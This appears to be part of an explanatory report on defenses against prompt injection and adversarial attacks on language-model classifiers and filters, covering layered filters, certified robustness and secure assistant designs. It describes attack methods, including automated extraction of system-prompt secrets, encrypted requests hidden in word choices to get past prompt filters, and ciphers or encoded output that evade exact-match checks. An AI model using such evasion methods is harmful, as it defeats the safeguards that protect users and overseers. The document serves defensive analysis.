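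In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested some stacked defenses. They hid three secrets, including a password-like token, in a chatbot's instructions. An automated attacker tried to extract them with ten messages per round, revising its approach after each one. One defense filtered inputs with a list of forbidden text patterns, then with a language model that looked for injections. Of the five defenses that broke in the extended test, this one broke first, with a near-total leak in round 39, after at most 390 attacks. The researchers didn't test the two filters separately, so the result can't show how closely their failures were related.

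A larger stack did much better. It combined the input filters with security rules, markers around the user's text and instructions about whose orders take priority. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the scores were too low for any of the three secrets to have appeared word for word. When used alone, each defense had allowed a near-total leak within 300 rounds. Layering can therefore help a lot, though this result comes from a single run of 500 rounds.

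Layers are less likely to fail together if they check different things. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, checks both the incoming text and the assistant's actions. A cleverly worded email might get past the first check, but the second could still catch the assistant sending a password to a stranger.

A second filter also adds false positives. If each filter flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages, the pair flags between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. A fair test compares the pair with a single filter set to the same false positive rate as the pair.

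### Guarantees against listed edits

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's answer. An ordinary test gives only a lower bound on the attack success rate, while a certificate gives an upper bound that holds for any attack within that set.

#### Interval bounds

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist every combination of listed synonym swaps. A typical film review in their test had about 10^31 permitted versions, far too many to try, so their method calculates a range that must contain the classifier's score for every version.

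A toy classifier shows the idea. It adds up one number per word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Its number | Lowest among its synonyms | Highest among its synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| fun | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| despite | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| flaws | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | **1.7** | **0.2** | **2.3** |

The lowest possible total is 0.2, so no combination of swaps can make the review negative. Eight synonyms for each word would give 6,561 versions, but the calculation uses only the lowest number in each row.

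A real classifier represents each word as hundreds of numbers and passes them through several layers. The method finds the lowest and highest value of each number, then calculates the resulting range at each layer. These ranges include combinations that no actual word produces, so they are wider than necessary, and the classifier may be safe on a text even when the method can't prove it. To narrow the ranges, Jia and colleagues trained the classifier to do well on the worst case within them.

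Their best model was certified correct on 74.2 percent of film reviews. It was still correct on 75 percent after a search for harmful swaps, so its true accuracy under the worst swaps lies between the two figures. The defense lowered clean accuracy from 89 to 81 percent. By the identity in the first section, the attack success rate for these swaps could be at most about 8 percent. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than 3 hours for the search.

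The method hasn't scaled well. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT the ranges become too wide to use, because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, extended the guarantee to a review that follows any number of copies of a passage, with synonym swaps allowed throughout. Their best result was a clean accuracy of 83.7 percent, with certificates for 72.2 percent of reviews. This guarantee is stronger than the one from 2019, but the models were still tiny, with two layers and no pretraining. The method certified nothing against synonym swaps for models trained in the ordinary way.

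#### Randomized smoothing

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) can certify larger models. It makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with randomly chosen related words, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers.

The vote is hard to shift because similar words have similar lists of replacements. Suppose "great" and "superb" each have 100 possible replacements and share 90 of them. An attacker who swaps one for the other changes the random choice at most 10 percent of the time. After two such swaps, at least 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) of the random copies are unaffected, so the vote can move by at most 19 points. A vote of 85 to 15 would still be won by at least 66 to 34. With five swaps, the vote could move by 41 points, and the guarantee would fail.

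Ye and colleagues certified that a BERT model would classify 87.35 percent of film reviews correctly even if the attacker could swap every word that had a listed synonym. An ordinary BERT model's accuracy fell from 91 percent to 20.1 percent under the TextFooler attack. The certificate is statistical because it relies on a sample of randomly altered copies of each review, but the chance of error can be set low.

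Results vary widely with the kind of text. On Amazon reviews, the method certified only 24.92 percent. The method can also lower accuracy, because more random replacement makes the vote steadier but the text harder to classify. On film reviews, raising the maximum number of replacements per word from 100 to 1,000 cut a smaller model's clean accuracy from 88 to 68 percent. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96 to 82 percent as its robustness increased.

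Smoothing also works with large language models, but it has drawbacks. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 altered copies of each text. Its guarantee covered an average of 1.6 changed words in film-review sentences and 3.5 in news articles. The guarantee applies to the text after a language model has removed the less important words. In separate tests on a different model, attacks that alter characters or words still succeeded on 27 to 41 percent of texts.

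#### Why a free rewrite escapes

The synonym certificates cover only the swaps on a list. In the 50,000-word vocabulary that Jia and colleagues examined, about half the words have no listed synonym. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who replaces one of those words, adds a word or misspells one. Ye and colleagues left words outside the list to future work.

Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem, because chains of near-synonyms soon connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbors, and the neighbors' neighbors, one group of 19,122 words contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

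Another approach is to delete words at random, which gives a guarantee against added, removed and replaced words. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a simple bound. If the method deletes each word with probability d and the attacker makes r edits, then:

**Largest possible change in a label's share of the vote = 1 − d^r**

With d at 90 percent, six edits can move the vote by 47 points and seven can move it by 52. Even a unanimous vote is therefore safe against at most six edits, and the classifier has to produce that vote from copies that each keep about a tenth of the words. Protecting a 20-word message against a complete rewrite would require a d of almost 97 percent, which would leave less than one word per copy on average, too little text for any classifier to do its job.

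*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by varying the deletion rate with the length of the text, and reports that the median number of altered texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 words, with 50,000 possible replacements for each, that increase corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by about 10 million.

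Paraphrasing usually changes far more of a text than a certificate for six edits covers. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text and found that paraphrasing reduced its accuracy more than synonym swaps did. A spammer can paraphrase as much as they like, so such a certificate, or one for any number of listed synonyms, gives the operator little protection.

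Readers should also check what a paper means by "certified". *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports a certified robust accuracy of 90.7 percent for sorting questions by topic, based on running an attack program on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. This is equivalent to a measured attack success rate of 9.3 percent, which a stronger attack might exceed. Clean accuracy fell from 72.6 to 63.3 percent.

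### What a fast filter can't rule out

For some filters, it may be impossible to guarantee protection against every rewrite. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that check prompts before a language model sees them. They proved that for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but is quick to set. One example is to square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. Whoever chose the large number knows its prime factors and can use a shortcut, while everyone else has to go through all the steps. The attack then works like this:

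1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks like any other.
4. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and obeys.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't look inside it when checking prompts. The model must also decode such prompts, and Ball and colleagues built theirs to do so. They acknowledge that its behavior is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones.

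A more ordinary example of the same problem is a request written in a cipher that a large chatbot can decode but a small filter can't. A small filter may therefore miss something that the model behind it can process.

The result doesn't give an attack success rate for any existing filter, and a filter could still stop nearly every attack that people actually try. It doesn't cover filters that can examine the model's internals or that have as much computing power as the model. It also has little bearing on spam, because a person has to be able to read the advertisement.

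Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, even filters with more computing time than the model. Their result applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognize, as it might be in a long business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognize.

### Designs that tolerate a miss

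In the test by Deep and colleagues, the only defense that held by itself was a check of this easy kind. A few lines of ordinary code compared each reply with the chatbot's secret instructions and blocked any reply that repeated part of them. The attacker could talk the chatbot into revealing a secret, but had no way to talk the code into letting it through. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, with the check either alone or combined with the other defenses. (The six runs they describe, at 5,000 attacks each, would come to 30,000.)

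The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers detected leaks by matching text, much as the filter did. A leak that the filter missed would probably have gone uncounted too. They acknowledge that neither method would catch a secret that the chatbot had reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Finding zero leaks therefore shows that the filter blocks exact copies, but not that the secrets were safe from an attacker who asks for them backwards. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

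Their other recommendation, to keep secrets out of the prompt, is more reliable. If a separate program holds the password and logs in when needed, the chatbot can't reveal it, whatever an attacker writes.

The same reasoning applies to what an assistant can do. At an attack success rate of 33.7 percent and a cost of $50,000 per successful attack, the email assistant in the earlier example had an expected loss of $337,000 a month. Suppose it could only draft replies for a person to review and send, and this reduced the average cost of a successful attack to $50. With the same filter and success rate, the expected loss would be $337 a month.

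Willison calls the most dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Poireault reports that Meta has turned this into a "rule of two", under which an assistant may have at most two of the three unless a person approves its actions. Fogel, the OWASP contributor, said both ideas help limit damage but are incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three.

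CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, keeps more of the assistant's abilities. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another reads the emails and web pages but can't take any action. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks the source of each piece of information. If a hidden instruction changes the address a document should go to, the software can trace the address to an untrusted email and block the message or ask the user.

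Such designs have drawbacks. Someone has to write the rules about which information may go where, and users who get too many requests for approval may stop reading them. An assistant that plans before it reads any untrusted text can't handle a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan has to come from that text. And an injection can still make a summary false without triggering any forbidden action.

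For some classifiers, no other kind of defense can replace better detection. When a hate-speech filter misses an abusive post, people see it, and no exact check can recognize every insult. The operator can limit how far new accounts' posts spread or make reporting easier, but most of the protection still comes from catching more abuse. For such a filter, a series of small gains may be the best option.

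### Unsolved, with very low measured rates

Fogel, who also works for the security company Pillar Security, said in June 2026 that prompt injection remained unsolved at the design level. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the content of web pages as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably enforces which parts the model may obey. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can older kinds of injection attack, and OpenAI took a similar view that month.

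Measured attack success rates have fallen a long way. On a set of fixed attacks, with 15 attempts each, the rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2 percent for Opus 5. In the browser test, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, after which The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved prompt injection in the browser.

Fogel's claim and the test results can both be true. Fogel claims that nothing in the design prevents a successful injection, while the tests measure how often particular attacks work. A system without such protection may still have resisted every attack tried so far.

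### Telling a change of kind from an increment

An operator can put four questions to any new defense.

- **What would happen if the classifier missed every attack?** In the expected-loss formula, this means setting the residual rate to 100 percent. If the loss is still tolerable, the system no longer depends on the classifier.
- **Does the attack success rate level off as the attacker's budget grows?** If it keeps climbing, the defense has only made the search longer. A flat line is better evidence if someone can explain why further searching won't help.
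- **Can the developers state what an attacker can't do, without listing known attacks?** "The assistant can't send email without approval" is such a statement, and an engineer can check it by reading the code. "It blocks 99 percent of our test attacks" isn't.
- **Does that limit cover what a real attacker would try?** A certificate for synonym swaps passes the previous test but fails this one if the attacker can rewrite the message.

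| Defense | Limit that no search can overcome | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on one-word changes | None | Change a second word |
| A second, similar filter | None | Search against both filters |
| Certificate for listed synonyms | Those swaps can't change a certified answer | Rewrite the message |
| Exact check for a secret in replies | An exact copy can't get out | Ask for the secret in code |
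| No secret in the prompt | The chatbot can't reveal it | Attack the program that holds it |
| No power to send email | The assistant can't send anything | Mislead the person who does |

The limits in the table depend on the software working as intended. Attacks are still possible against even the last two defenses, but rewording the message is no longer enough, and the operator can protect the remaining target by other means.

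By these tests, auto mode is a very large improvement to the same kind of defense, because its protection still depends on classifiers recognizing a bad instruction or a bad action. Keeping the assistant in a browser profile without access to a bank account is a different kind of defense for that account, because it works even if the classifiers miss everything.
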